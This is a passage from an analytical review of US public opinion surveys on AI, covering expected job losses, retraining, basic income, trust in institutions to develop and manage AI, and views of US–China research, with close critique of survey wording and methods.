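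Wording probably affected the Wisconsin order too. The two leading items included the words "false" and "misleading", which make the use sound plainly wrong. Three of the five items at or near the bottom of the order mentioned a benefit, such as solving crimes or finding terrorists, and 40% to 42% of respondents were concerned about them. Half were concerned about police classifying citizens as potential criminals, which was described without any benefit. Some of that gap may reflect whether people had just read a reason to approve, though the uses also differ in other ways.

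## Job losses and who should pay for retraining

In the first survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, in autumn 2017, 73% of American adults thought greater use of AI would eliminate more jobs in the United States than it created. But only 23% of workers were "very" or "somewhat" worried that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their own job. Northeastern and Gallup asked both questions again in 2019, in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

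| Answer | US, 2017 | US, 2019 | Canada, 2019 | UK, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 73% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | 14% | 16% | 24% | 23% |
| AI will have no impact on the number of jobs | 13% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| Workers worried about their own job | 23% | 17% | 37% | 34% |

In 2017, 63% of Americans also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, with 71% of liberals and 60% of conservatives expecting this. Blue-collar workers were more likely than white-collar workers to expect a net loss of jobs (82% vs. 71%) but less likely to expect more inequality (59% vs. 66%). Given Gallup's published margins of error for these groups, chance could explain the difference on inequality but not the difference on jobs.

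The answers about jobs do not support Joseph Aoun's broader claim, in his foreword to the 2018 report, that most Americans agree AI "poses a great threat to our economy". According to Northeastern University's *New Northeastern-Gallup poll*, 67% of Americans in 2019 expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on work and life over the next ten years. If that figure covers all adults, at least 38% (67 + 71 − 100) expected both a good effect overall and fewer jobs.

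### Why so few workers feared for their own jobs

Northeastern University and Gallup attribute the gap between 73% and 23% to Americans' tendency to rate their own lives more positively than the state of the country. Their 2018 report concludes that some workers may be underestimating how much AI will affect them. Consistent with this explanation, 42% of Americans in 2019 thought their skills and education would never become outdated, compared with 28% of Canadians and 29% of Britons.

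AI could eliminate more jobs than it creates while most workers keep theirs, so the two beliefs are consistent. If AI eliminated 15 of every 100 jobs and created 5 new ones, there would be a net loss of 10 jobs, but 85 of the 100 workers would keep theirs. Gallup did not ask how large the loss would be, so people who expected a loss of 1% of jobs gave the same answer as people who expected a loss of 50%.

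Whether workers were too optimistic depends on how many jobs are at risk, and Gallup's publications cite very different estimates. The 2018 report cites a forecast that 47% of American jobs are at risk, which would mean that far too few workers (23%) were worried. A 2019 Gallup article cites an OECD study of 21 countries that puts only 9% of jobs at high risk of automation. By that estimate, the share of workers who were worried was more than twice the share of jobs at high risk.

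A better test of optimism would ask workers to estimate both their own chance of losing their job to AI within ten years and the share of all American workers who will lose theirs in that time. In a representative sample, the average personal risk should equal the national share. If the average personal estimate were much lower, workers as a group would be rating their own jobs as safer than other people's.

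Workers' fears seem to have been at least partly realistic. Those without a bachelor's degree, who tend to hold the jobs most exposed to automation, were almost twice as likely to be worried as graduates (28% compared with 15%).

Worrying about losing a job is also different from expecting to lose it. In a separate Gallup poll in April 2017, only 8% of workers thought they were likely to be laid off in the next 12 months for any reason, so many of the 23% who were worried must have been looking further ahead or worrying about something they considered unlikely. Other workers may have expected to lose their job without minding much, because they were close to retirement or sure of finding another. This group was probably small. When Gallup asked in other research how likely people were to lose their jobs to new technology within 20 years, 72% thought it unlikely, close to the 77% of workers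 who were not worried.

Personal worry about job loss depends on more than expectations for the country. Between 2017 and 2019 it fell by six points in the United States, while the share expecting a net loss of jobs barely changed. Unemployment fell from a little over 4% to 3.6%, which may have reassured people, but Gallup also switched from paper to online questionnaires, which may have affected the results. Canadian and British workers were about twice as worried as Americans, even though fewer people in Canada and Britain expected a net loss and similar shares of workers in all three countries said their employers had cut jobs because of technology. The Canadian and British samples came from volunteer panels, which may account for some of the difference.

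Americans also appeared to change their minds about how AI compared with other threats to jobs. In 2017, 58% considered AI a greater threat than immigration and offshoring together. In 2019, a majority considered offshoring a greater threat than AI. The different comparison is unlikely to explain the change, because offshoring alone should worry people less than offshoring and immigration combined.

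Fear for one's own job has since risen. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The question is similar but not identical to the one from 2017, so the four-point difference from 23% means little. The one-year rise is better evidence, and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also finds growing concern about jobs among young adults. Americans also remain pessimistic about jobs nationally. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to grow the economy but not add jobs.

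### How many respondents had a job

The 23% is based on Gallup's count of 2,871 employed people among the 3,297 respondents, which is implausibly high, especially given the respondents' ages. Only 1,123 respondents were between 18 and 50. Even if all of them had jobs, 1,748 (80%) of the remaining 2,174, nearly all of whom were over 50, would also have had to be working.

Gallup may have counted everyone who answered the questions about work, including retired people, who have no job to lose and would have lowered the share who were worried. But this cannot have changed the result much, because Gallup also published results for the 1,611 respondents whose type of job it recorded. Among these, 19% of white-collar and 26% of blue-collar workers were worried, so the combined figure must be between those two.

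### The Oxford question on jobs

Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to the Oxford survey whether they agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate". YouGov randomly assigned each person to see this statement either with no time frame or with "in 10 years", "in 20 years" or "in 50 years" added.

| Time frame | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
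| None | 484 | 26.6% | 48.8% | 24.5% |
| 10 years | 510 | 21.1% | 52.9% | 26.0% |
| 20 years | 497 | 21.5% | 52.3% | 26.0% |
| 50 years | 509 | 22.1% | 54.2% | 23.7% |

The time frame made no significant difference. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five. With about 500 respondents in each group, two percentages near 50% must differ by about 6 points to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

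Zhang and Dafoe found the result puzzling, because machines should be able to do more human work in 50 years than in 10. They suggest that respondents expected upheaval in the next decade, and then expected institutions to adapt and the labour market to settle. But if people had expected a recovery, agreement with the 50-year statement should have been noticeably higher than with the 10-year one, and it was only one point higher. A simpler explanation is that people paid little attention to the date, since each respondent saw only one time frame and couldn't compare it with the others. Asking the same person about all three would show whether they expected the effect on jobs to change.

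The Oxford result looks much less pessimistic than Gallup's, with 49% disagreeing that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, against 73% expecting a net loss. (Gallup set no time limit, so the Oxford version without one is the fairest comparison.) Much of this gap comes from the form of the question. Gallup's published answers have no "don't know" category, while a quarter of Oxford respondents chose that option. Among those who gave an opinion, disagreement was

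48.8 / (48.8 + 26.6) = 65%

Oxford's 65% and Gallup's 73% still measure different things. A person who expects AI to leave the number of jobs unchanged should disagree with the Oxford statement, but would have chosen "no impact" in the Gallup survey. Oxford's 65% should therefore be compared with 86% in the Gallup survey, which adds the 13% who chose "no impact" to the 73%. The gap between the surveys is then 21 points, nearly as wide as it first appeared.

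People's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given could explain part of the remaining difference between the Oxford and Gallup results. It would have raised agreement with Oxford's statement that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate, whereas Gallup asked people to choose between outcomes. The samples also differed, and Oxford's may have included an unusual number of people with programming experience. A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, that automation and AI will eliminate more jobs than they create.

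Zhang and Dafoe adapted their statement from one that the US National Science Foundation used in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003, which referred to "computers and factory automation". Agreement was 12 points lower in 2018 than in 2003, and "don't know" answers were 18 points higher. Disagreement must therefore have fallen by about 6 points, so the public had become less certain about whether machines destroy jobs. Zhang and Dafoe point out that the new wording, or the move from telephone to online interviews, may have caused some of the change.

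### Who should retrain workers, and who should pay

In 2017, 51% of workers agreed that they would need more training to find another job at a similar salary if technology took theirs. Gallup reports that 43% were confident of getting that training and 25% were not. Workers aged 51 to 65 were less confident (34%) than those aged 18 to 35 (52%). Only 12% of adults had made career decisions based on what they knew about AI.

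When asked who should pay to retrain people who lose their jobs to new technology, 61% of adults chose employers and 50% chose the federal government. Unions and trade associations followed at 37%, then state government (35%), workers themselves (27%), local government (23%) and colleges and universities (14%). People could choose as many as they liked, and they averaged about two and a half choices each. Many evidently wanted to divide the cost, so the result does not show that Americans wanted employers to pay instead of the government.

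The question also did not specify which employer should pay. A company that replaces its staff with software has little reason to train them for work elsewhere unless the law requires it, and a prospective employer may prefer to hire people who already have the skills. Respondents who chose "employers" might have wanted a legal duty to pay for retraining, a tax on companies that lay people off, or companies to pay voluntarily.

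In 2019, 73% of Americans thought employers should pay for retraining, 12 points more than in 2017. Northeastern University gives the same percentage for a different question, on who should make lifelong learning more affordable. Gallup and Northeastern University's *U.S., U.K. and Canadian residents call for a unified skills strategy* shows that the lifelong learning question opened with a statement that many people "may require financial assistance". The matching percentages may be a coincidence, but they make it less certain which question the 73% belongs to.

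Part of the growth in demand for employer training comes from a change in the questionnaire. In 2017, when workers could pick only one option, 49% preferred training offered by an employer, 21% an in-person university course and 16% an online university course. In 2019, when they could pick up to three, 70% chose training from an employer.

Most Americans in the 2019 survey thought the main institutions were not doing enough to meet the need for lifelong learning. Northeastern University reports that 78% thought this of government, 75% of higher education and 71% of large businesses. Respondents could answer only yes or no to a question that assumed the need existed, which made criticism easy. The answers also don't show what people wanted instead. Someone who thinks the government does too little may want a federal training programme, or may think government is bad at training and should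 leave it to others.

Higher Ed Dive reports that only 22% of Americans agreed that colleges were preparing graduates well for future jobs involving technology. When asked about obstacles to further training, 65% named cost and 61% named lack of time. These answers suggest that many workers would need time away from their jobs as well as free courses.

Support for retraining seems to have lasted. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, which describes a later multi-year study, reports that many adults in both countries, across party lines, wanted government to respond to AI-related job losses with retraining.

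### A basic income for displaced workers

In 2017, 48% of Americans supported a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government, as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and 52% did not. Support was 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. This 37-point gap was about three times as wide as the gap between the parties on regulating companies that use AI.

Gallup's question described a payment to every adult below a certain income, so the programme was not universal. In 2019 Gallup described a payment to every adult, and support was lower.

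| Result | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults in favour | 48% | 43% |
| Without a bachelor's degree | 51% | 38% to 42% |
| With a bachelor's degree or more | 42% | 51% to 54% |
| Supporters willing to pay higher taxes for it | 46% | 75% |
| Supporters who want companies that gain from AI to pay | 80% | 75% |

The ranges for 2019 cover the education groups that Gallup published. The new definition might explain why overall support fell, since paying everyone costs more and sends money to people who do not need it. It does not easily explain why graduates became more favourable than people without a degree. Andrew Yang was campaigning for the Democratic presidential nomination on a basic income in 2019, which may have changed who identified with the idea.

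Willingness to pay higher taxes also rose too much to be explained only by less committed supporters dropping out. In 2017, 22% of all adults were supporters who would pay (0.48 × 0.46). If all of them had remained in favour and nobody else had become willing to pay, they would have made up 51% of supporters in 2019 (22 / 43), not 75%. Either opinion changed considerably in 18 months or the change in method affected the answers.

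Gallup asked only supporters of a basic income how to fund it, so the 80% who wanted companies to pay in 2017 made up 38% of all adults. Some opponents might also have preferred a tax on companies that gain from AI to a tax on themselves.

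## Whom people trusted to develop and manage AI

Americans in the Oxford survey had the most confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to develop AI in the public's best interests. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about managing AI, technology companies (42%) came first, ahead of the federal government (27%). Facebook came last on both questions.

### Confidence to develop and confidence to manage

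Zhang and Dafoe first asked respondents how much confidence they had in organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". They then asked how much confidence respondents had in organisations to "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's best interests. Respondents could answer "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much", "no confidence" or "I don't know". For each question, they rated five randomly chosen organisations, shown together in a grid.

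Each figure in the table is the sum of the weighted percentages for "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence in the report's appendix. A dash means the organisation was not on the list for that question.

| Organisation | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | – |
| US military | 49% | – |
| Technology companies | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
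| Intergovernmental research organisations (such as CERN) | 41% | 37% |
| Amazon | 40% | 35% |
| Non-profit AI research organisations (such as OpenAI) | 40% | – |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| National Security Agency | 38% | – |
| Apple | 37% | 33% |
| FBI | 35% | – |
| CIA | 35% | – |
| NATO | 30% | – |
| US civilian government | 30% | – |
| Partnership on AI | – | 39% |
| Non-government scientific organisations (such as AAAI) | – | 38% |
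| United Nations | – | 29% |
| International organisations (such as the UN and EU) | – | 28% |
| US federal government | – | 27% |
| US state governments | – | 27% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

For managing AI, Zhang and Dafoe's text gives figures of 41% for technology companies and 26% for the federal government, but the appendix percentages add up to 41.8% and 27.1%. The text also mentions 15 organisations for each question, but the appendix lists 13 for managing AI. The number of people who rated each one (769 on average) fits a list of 13.

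Gaps of less than about 5 points could be due to chance, so university researchers and the military were effectively tied, as were most adjacent groups in the table.

Seven organisations appear on both lists, and six scored lower for managing AI than for developing it. The average drop across all seven was 3.4 points. Only the drops for Google and Microsoft, about 6 points each, are too large to attribute to chance. Respondents seem to have been slightly more willing to let companies build AI than oversee it, but most people's answers probably depended more on the organisation than on the task.

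Zhang and Dafoe used different lists of organisations for developing and managing AI, leaving some off one list because it "seemed inappropriate" to ask about them. University researchers and the military, the two most trusted to develop AI, were not on the list for managing it. If they had been, technology companies might not have come first on that list. The list also had no regulator with technical staff, such as an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, so people who wanted one could not choose it.

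Both questions combine ability with motives. A respondent could be sure that Google would build excellent AI but have no confidence that it would be for the public's benefit, or could think the federal government meant well but could not keep up with the technology. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that they measured only trust to act in the public interest, and suggest that later surveys ask separately about competence, transparency and honesty.

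### Whether Americans distrusted technology companies

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe describe trust in the institutions that would manage AI as "low to moderate". Opinion on technology companies was nearly evenly divided. When asked about developing AI, 44% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in these companies and 43% had little or none. For managing AI, 42% had at least a fair amount of confidence and 45% had little or none. Most of the rest answered "don't know".

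Respondents trusted government much less to manage AI. 27% had confidence in the federal government, compared with 42% for technology companies and 21% for Facebook, and 60% had little or no confidence in it. State governments scored the same, so dislike of then-President Donald Trump is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Confidence was not low in every part of government. Confidence in the military to develop AI was 20 points higher than in the civilian government, and 17% of respondents had "a great deal" of confidence in the military, more than in any other organisation on either list. Respondents also had more confidence in the intelligence agencies and the FBI than in the civilian government. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that the public trusted non-governmental organisations more than governmental ones to manage AI, which is true of the organisations they listed.

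More people had confidence in technology companies than in scientific organisations to manage AI, but this gap disappears when "don't know" answers are excluded. About one in five people answered "don't know" about scientific organisations and about the Partnership on AI (an association of technology companies, academics and civil society groups), compared with 13% for technology companies. Among those who gave an opinion, 48% had confidence in each of the three.

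People were also less confident in particular companies than in "tech companies" as a category. The five named companies averaged 36% for developing AI and 32% for managing it, against 44% and 42% for the category. Facebook accounts for part of the gap, but the other four still averaged only 40% and 35%. Microsoft, however, matched the category on developing AI and was 4 points behind on managing it, a difference that could be chance.

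One possible reason is that people think of companies they like when they read the general term, while a company's name also reminds them of its scandals. Seeing Facebook in the same grid may also have raised ratings of "tech companies" by comparison, or lowered them by worsening people's view of the whole industry. Because the organisations were selected at random, this can be tested with the public data. About a third of the 758 people who rated technology companies on managing AI should also have been shown Facebook, which is enough to detect an effect of roughly 8 points.

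Although Americans had more confidence in companies than in government, 70% of respondents in the first Northeastern–Gallup survey wanted the federal government to protect personal data by doing more to regulate companies that use AI. In the Oxford survey, 60% had little or no confidence in the federal government. If both figures held for the whole population, at least 30% of Americans (70 + 60 − 100) wanted more regulation from a government they doubted could manage AI well.

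Most Americans wanted more regulation although confidence in companies was higher than confidence in the government. Some may have considered a poor regulator better than none. Zhang and Dafoe cite a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which people who distrusted others tended to want more government regulation even where they thought the government corrupt, and a later one by Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba, which found that people prefer regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. The American results fit the first study better, but both studies concern differences between individuals, and national percentages from two separate surveys cannot test them properly.

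### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Of the Oxford respondents who rated Facebook, 41% had no confidence in it to develop AI. The next highest figure on that question was 27%, for the FBI. The survey's timing may have affected Facebook's result. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress on 10 and 11 April, and Cambridge Analytica announced its closure on 2 May. YouGov began questioning respondents five weeks later.

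The scandal cannot be the only cause. In Zhang and Dafoe's July 2017 pilot, eight months before the story broke, respondents already had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in other organisations to develop and regulate AI. Other surveys from 2017 and 2018 also found that people trusted Facebook less than its rivals, particularly with personal data.

Facebook already ranked low in the pilot, before the scandal, but the pilot cannot show how much further the scandal reduced confidence in the company. The pilot's respondents were Mechanical Turk workers, who differ from the general public, so a change between the pilot and the main survey could come from the difference in samples. The scandal may also have reduced confidence in Google and the other companies that collect personal data. If so, the gap between Facebook and its rivals would understate the scandal's effect on Facebook.

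### Organisations few people knew

Zhang and Dafoe wrote short descriptions of organisations the public was unlikely to know. Respondents could read one by holding the mouse over the name, so people who did not, or who answered on a phone, may have seen only the name.

Some of the descriptions were less neutral than others. OpenAI's said that it "seeks to develop safe AI", and the one for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, mentioned "responsible use of AI". CERN's said only that it was a European organisation running the world's largest particle physics laboratory. Google and the federal government had no description, so respondents read no similar statement about their aims.

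This probably helped OpenAI and AAAI somewhat, but not enough to put either ahead of technology companies. Of those surveyed, 40% expressed confidence in non-profit AI research organisations, such as OpenAI, to develop AI, about the same as for research organisations such as CERN. Non-profits also had the highest share of "don't know" answers on either list, 23%. Excluding those answers, confidence in non-profits rises to 52%, close to the 51% for technology companies.

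OpenAI was a non-profit when the survey took place. In March 2019 it announced a restructuring into a "capped-profit" company, which limits how much its investors can earn. The 40% therefore measures confidence in a type of organisation, with a little-known non-profit as the example, rather than early public trust in the company that later released ChatGPT.

The survey included CERN, whose purpose is not to build AI, because some researchers had proposed a politically neutral international AI laboratory modelled on it to reduce the dangers of competition between rival states. Respondents had more confidence in an organisation of this kind to manage AI (37%) than in the United Nations (29%). The question did not describe the proposal, so the result shows only that respondents viewed a scientific body more favourably than a political one.

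### Wisconsin's results and the effect of the scale

Calice and colleagues asked a similar question in early 2020, about how much people trusted 12 groups to keep "society's best interest in mind" during the development of AI. University scientists were again the most trusted group. How much people trusted them depends on how one interprets the five answer options: "do not trust", "mostly do not trust", "somewhat trust", "mostly trust" and "trust very much".

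| Group | Mostly trust or trust very much | With "somewhat trust" included |
|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 23.2% | 62.3% |
| Law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI | 19.0% | 54.0% |
| Industry scientists | 17.8% | 57.6% |
| US court system | 17.6% | 53.6% |
| Digital rights groups | 17.3% | 54.9% |
| White House | 16.4% | 42.1% |
| Amazon | 14.9% | 46.1% |
| Apple | 14.4% | 45.1% |
| Google | 14.0% | 45.1% |
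| Regulatory agencies that oversee AI | 13.6% | 52.6% |
| Facebook | 9.5% | 29.5% |
| Congress | 8.5% | 34.6% |

The share of Americans who trusted university scientists depends on whether "somewhat trust" counts as trust. It is less than a quarter in the first column, which excludes that answer, and a majority in the second, which includes it. "Somewhat trust" is the middle answer, so people without an opinion may have chosen it, but its wording is positive.

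Whether Americans trusted regulators more than technology companies depends on whether "somewhat trust" is counted. Regulatory agencies came slightly below Amazon, Apple and Google when it was excluded, but at least 6 points ahead of all three when it was included, because few people trusted regulators strongly and few distrusted them completely. The question was also odd because it gave the Department of Defense as an example of a regulator.

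Oxford's scale had no middle answer, and "a fair amount of confidence" is stronger than "somewhat trust". As one would expect, Oxford's results fall between the two Wisconsin columns for every organisation covered by both surveys. Google's 39%, for instance, lies between 14.0% and 45.1%. The surveys show no clear rise or fall in trust between 2018 and 2020. Facebook was still far behind the other technology companies two years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

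### Party and other differences

Political party made a large difference to trust in two of the groups. The table includes people who chose "somewhat trust".

| Party | University scientists | White House | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 79.4% | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| Lean Democratic | 82.3% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Independents | 50.2% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| Lean Republican | 37.7% | 62.8% | 19.0% |
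| Republicans | 47.8% | 68.4% | 30.9% |

Calice and colleagues describe overall trust with the stricter count and party differences with the looser one, so their summary's figures for trust in scientists, 23% nationally and 79% among Democrats, can't be compared directly. By the stricter count, 34.8% of Democrats and 12.4% of Republicans trusted scientists.

The White House results reflect Donald Trump's presidency at least as much as any view of AI, and the partisan gap would probably have reversed under a Democrat. The gap over scientists has no such simple cause. It matters more for AI governance, because a panel of academic experts, which might seem neutral, would have started with the trust of most Democrats but only about half of Republicans. Distrust of Facebook was common to both parties.

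Among people aged 18 to 25, 31.0% trusted university scientists mostly or very much, compared with 14.0% of those aged 65 and over. People who scored high on the factual quiz about AI were more likely than low scorers to trust university scientists that much (29.1% against 18.0%), but also more likely to distrust Facebook (79.7% against 67.7%).

### How much of this trust concerned AI

Zhang and Dafoe think respondents' answers probably just reflected their general opinion of each institution. They cite a 2016 Pew survey in which large majorities had confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. The Oxford respondents put the same institutions in much the same order.

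The Wisconsin survey is a better check, because Calice and colleagues asked the same people about the same 12 groups twice, once about protecting data privacy and once about developing AI. By the stricter count, no group's result differed by more than 2 points between the two questions. University scientists scored 22.4% on privacy and 23.2% on AI, while Facebook scored 8.9% and 9.5%. Yet the tasks are quite different, since Congress, for example, can pass a privacy law but does not build AI.

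The close match between the two sets of answers suggests that people were rating the institutions, with little thought for the task. The questionnaire's layout may explain part of the match, since the two questions were next to each other and used the same list and answer options, which makes it easy to repeat an answer. A cleaner test would ask half of the respondents about AI and the other half about the institution in general. Until someone does that, the trust figures are a safer guide to which messengers and regulators people would accept than to what they thought about anyone's work on AI.

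### How AI researchers compared

AI researchers agreed with the public about scientists and Facebook but not about the military. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the leading AI and machine learning conferences. These researchers had high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

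The American public trusted the military almost as much as university researchers, and less than 30% trusted the United Nations. Some of the disagreement between the public and AI researchers may come from nationality rather than expertise. Leading AI conferences are international (only 34% of presenters at one of the main ones in 2017 had an American affiliation), and a researcher in Paris or Beijing has less reason than an American to feel protected by the US military. The researchers also had a stake in the question, since many belonged to the scientific organisations they rated so highly or worked for the companies they were rating.

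A government that gave its military a leading role in AI could expect broad public acceptance but reluctance among the people it would need to hire.

### Whether trust predicts support for AI

Researchers have found that people who trust the institutions involved with other new technologies tend to be more accepting of those technologies. Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a genetically modified crop is safe to eat, so they rely on their opinion of the people who make and regulate it. Zhang and Dafoe cite several studies in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting of modified foods. People who distrusted the food industry and trusted environmental watchdogs were more opposed.

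Studies of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, had similar results. Americans who had less confidence in the industry's business leaders, or who did not trust government agencies to protect them, considered the technology riskier. Consumers who distrusted the food industry were more reluctant to buy food made or packaged with nanotechnology.

Zhang and Dafoe report in their 2020 paper that trust in the organisations developing and managing AI "does not predict" support for developing it. This differs from the pattern for the other two technologies, which one would expect AI to share because the public depends on experts for all three. If the finding is right, a company or government that won the public's trust could not count on winning support for AI as well.

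The researchers sorted the organisations into four types: companies, international bodies, US government bodies and others, such as universities and non-profits. They then ran a regression to predict each person's support for developing AI, on a scale from −2 to 2, with "others" as the baseline. The coefficients were all close to zero, with standard errors of 0.02 or 0.03.

| Type of organisation | Regression on developing AI | Regression on managing AI |
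|---|---|---|
| Companies | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| International bodies | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| US government bodies | −0.01 | 0.02 |

A test of whether trust predicts support would normally look like this in outline:

support = a + b × (trust) + (demographic variables)

The coefficient b would show how much support rises as trust rises. Zhang and Dafoe's tables do not print the full equation, but they do give the number of terms in it, which is 79. The demographic groups that the Center for the Governance of AI lists in its account of the method produce 19 variables, once one group in each category serves as the baseline. An equation with the three types of organisation, the 19 demographic variables and every combination of the two has exactly the right number of terms:

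3 + 19 + (3 × 19) = 79

This seems to exclude any measure of how much people trusted the organisations. On this reading, the variable for companies equals 1 when the organisation being rated was a company and 0 otherwise, whatever rating the person gave. The computer chose the organisations at random, so whether someone rated Google or NATO has no connection with their support for AI. We would therefore expect coefficients near zero even if trust and support were closely linked.

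Other details fit this reading. The regression has 10,000 observations, one for each rating, although a person's support for AI is the same in all five of their rows. A baseline type makes sense for categories of organisation but not for trust scores. The regression on the importance of AI governance challenges, which Zhang and Dafoe describe as combining challenges with demographic variables, has the same structure. Its 259 terms are 12 challenges, 19 demographic variables and 228 combinations of the two.

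However, the count does not prove this, because three trust scores (for companies, international bodies and government) would also have produced 79 terms if Zhang and Dafoe had combined each score with the 19 demographic variables. Their table titles refer to respondents' trust in different types of actors, which suggests that this is what they meant to test. The version in the conference proceedings has the same coefficients, 79 terms and conclusion, so it does not resolve the question.

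The analysis code would show which variables went into the regression, and that would settle the question. Anyone can also run a simpler test with the public survey data by averaging each person's five ratings and checking whether people with higher averages were more supportive of AI. The test should adjust for which organisations each person rated, since someone assigned Facebook will have a lower average for that reason alone.

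Even a correct test might find only a weak link between trust and support for AI, because trust in some organisations can accompany support while trust in others accompanies opposition. With genetically modified foods, for example, people who trusted environmental watchdogs tended to be opposed. Similarly, someone who trusts AAAI because it promotes responsible use may be warier of AI than someone who trusts Amazon.

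*In AI We Trust* (2023), based on a nationally representative survey of American adults, reports that people with more trust in the main actors to manage AI responsibly were more supportive of AI. Part of the link was indirect, because people with more trust also saw AI's risks and benefits differently. The link also differed between liberals and conservatives, in strength or even direction, so a national average could hide the difference.

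Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, compared four possible explanations of opinion on AI among 981 American adults: trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, media use and knowledge. Trust was the strongest predictor and knowledge the weakest. They used an ordinary regression and a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and does not assume straight-line relationships.

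Eom and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Wisconsin group's follow-up survey of October 2025. Among respondents with the most favourable general attitude to science, 74.9% supported AI research, compared with 50.2% of those with the least favourable. The measure of attitude includes both trust in science and the belief that science and technology benefit society. People who hold that belief are likely to favour AI research anyway, so trust alone may account for only part of the 25-point gap.

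These results are all correlations. People may trust AI companies because they like AI, and general optimism about technology could produce both attitudes. Still, the later evidence suggests that AI more likely than not follows the same pattern as genetically modified foods and nanotechnology. Zhang and Dafoe's opposite finding is too uncertain to outweigh that evidence.

Zhang gives nuclear energy and genetically modified foods as examples of technologies whose development the public could influence. If trust affects support for AI as it affected support for modified foods, a scandal at one large company could turn people against AI as well as the company.

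### Trust in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 review of research, mainly from the United States and Britain, Dreksler and colleagues conclude that people still have low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and that trust in governments is often not high either. The Oxford results would fit that description.

Scientists have probably lost some of their advantage in public trust. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found that in May 2023, 69% of Americans had confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, down from 86% in January 2019, with a stark divide between the parties. Both the Oxford and the Wisconsin surveys took place before the pandemic could have changed these attitudes much. University scientists may still be the most trusted group, since trust in others may have fallen too. However, the 50% from 2018 is no longer a reliable estimate of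 trust in them.

Americans now have a clearer view of who should regulate AI than of whom they trust to do it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March from a randomly recruited panel thought government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked who should lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure.

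The 52% is better evidence that people wanted the federal government to act than that they trusted it. It is not directly comparable with the 27% who had confidence in the federal government in 2018, because the Oxford respondents rated how well the government would manage AI, while the Annenberg respondents chose who should take the lead. A person who expects the federal government to do the job badly may still prefer one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules.

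Other recent polls have measured trust in AI itself. Quinnipiac University reported in March 2026 that this trust "remains low". In the Wisconsin group's 2025 survey, 28.9% agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, are designed to operate in the public's best interest, while 41.6% disagreed. In the same survey, 22.3% agreed that they can make the right decisions without human supervision.

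In 2018, most people had not knowingly used a product they would have called AI, so they could judge only the organisations behind it. Many can now judge the products as well, and 53.3% of the 2025 respondents said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. A person can trust the company that makes a chatbot but not the chatbot's answers, or the reverse, so polls on trust in AI cannot replace the Oxford questions about who should develop and manage it.

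## The US–China AI race and cooperation with China

Respondents to the Oxford survey had about as much confidence in the US military as in university researchers to develop AI. But in a survey experiment on an AI arms race, only 48% agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and 49% agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how good each country's AI research was and how likely the two were to cooperate on particular problems.

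### Ratings of American and Chinese research

YouGov randomly chose one of the two countries for each respondent, who then rated its AI research and development compared with other industrialised countries.

| Rating | United States (988 people) | China (1,012 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Above average | 36.2% | 45.4% |
| Average | 26.1% | 16.7% |
| Below average | 5.0% | 3.9% |
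| Don't know | 23.0% | 26.7% |

Of all respondents, 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, and 53% rated Chinese research that highly. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Among people who gave a rating, the gap was wider, with 60% rating American research that highly and 72% Chinese research. On a scale from 0 ("below average") to 3 ("best in the world"), the American average was 0.08 lower than the Chinese one (p = 0.01), according to the Center for the Governance of AI.

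Nobody rated both countries, so these results do not show that most Americans thought China was ahead. A person who rated China above average might have given the United States the same rating or a higher one. If everyone had rated both, the share putting China but not the United States in the top two categories could have been anywhere from 7% to 53%. People may also have judged the countries by different standards, expecting more of the United States than of a country they still thought of as developing.

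In a podcast interview in January 2019, Baobao Zhang explained that the rating-scale format came from a Pew question about scientific achievement in general. She said a rating scale gives more detail than asking who is in the lead, which allows only one answer. As a result, the survey did not measure how many people believed China was winning.

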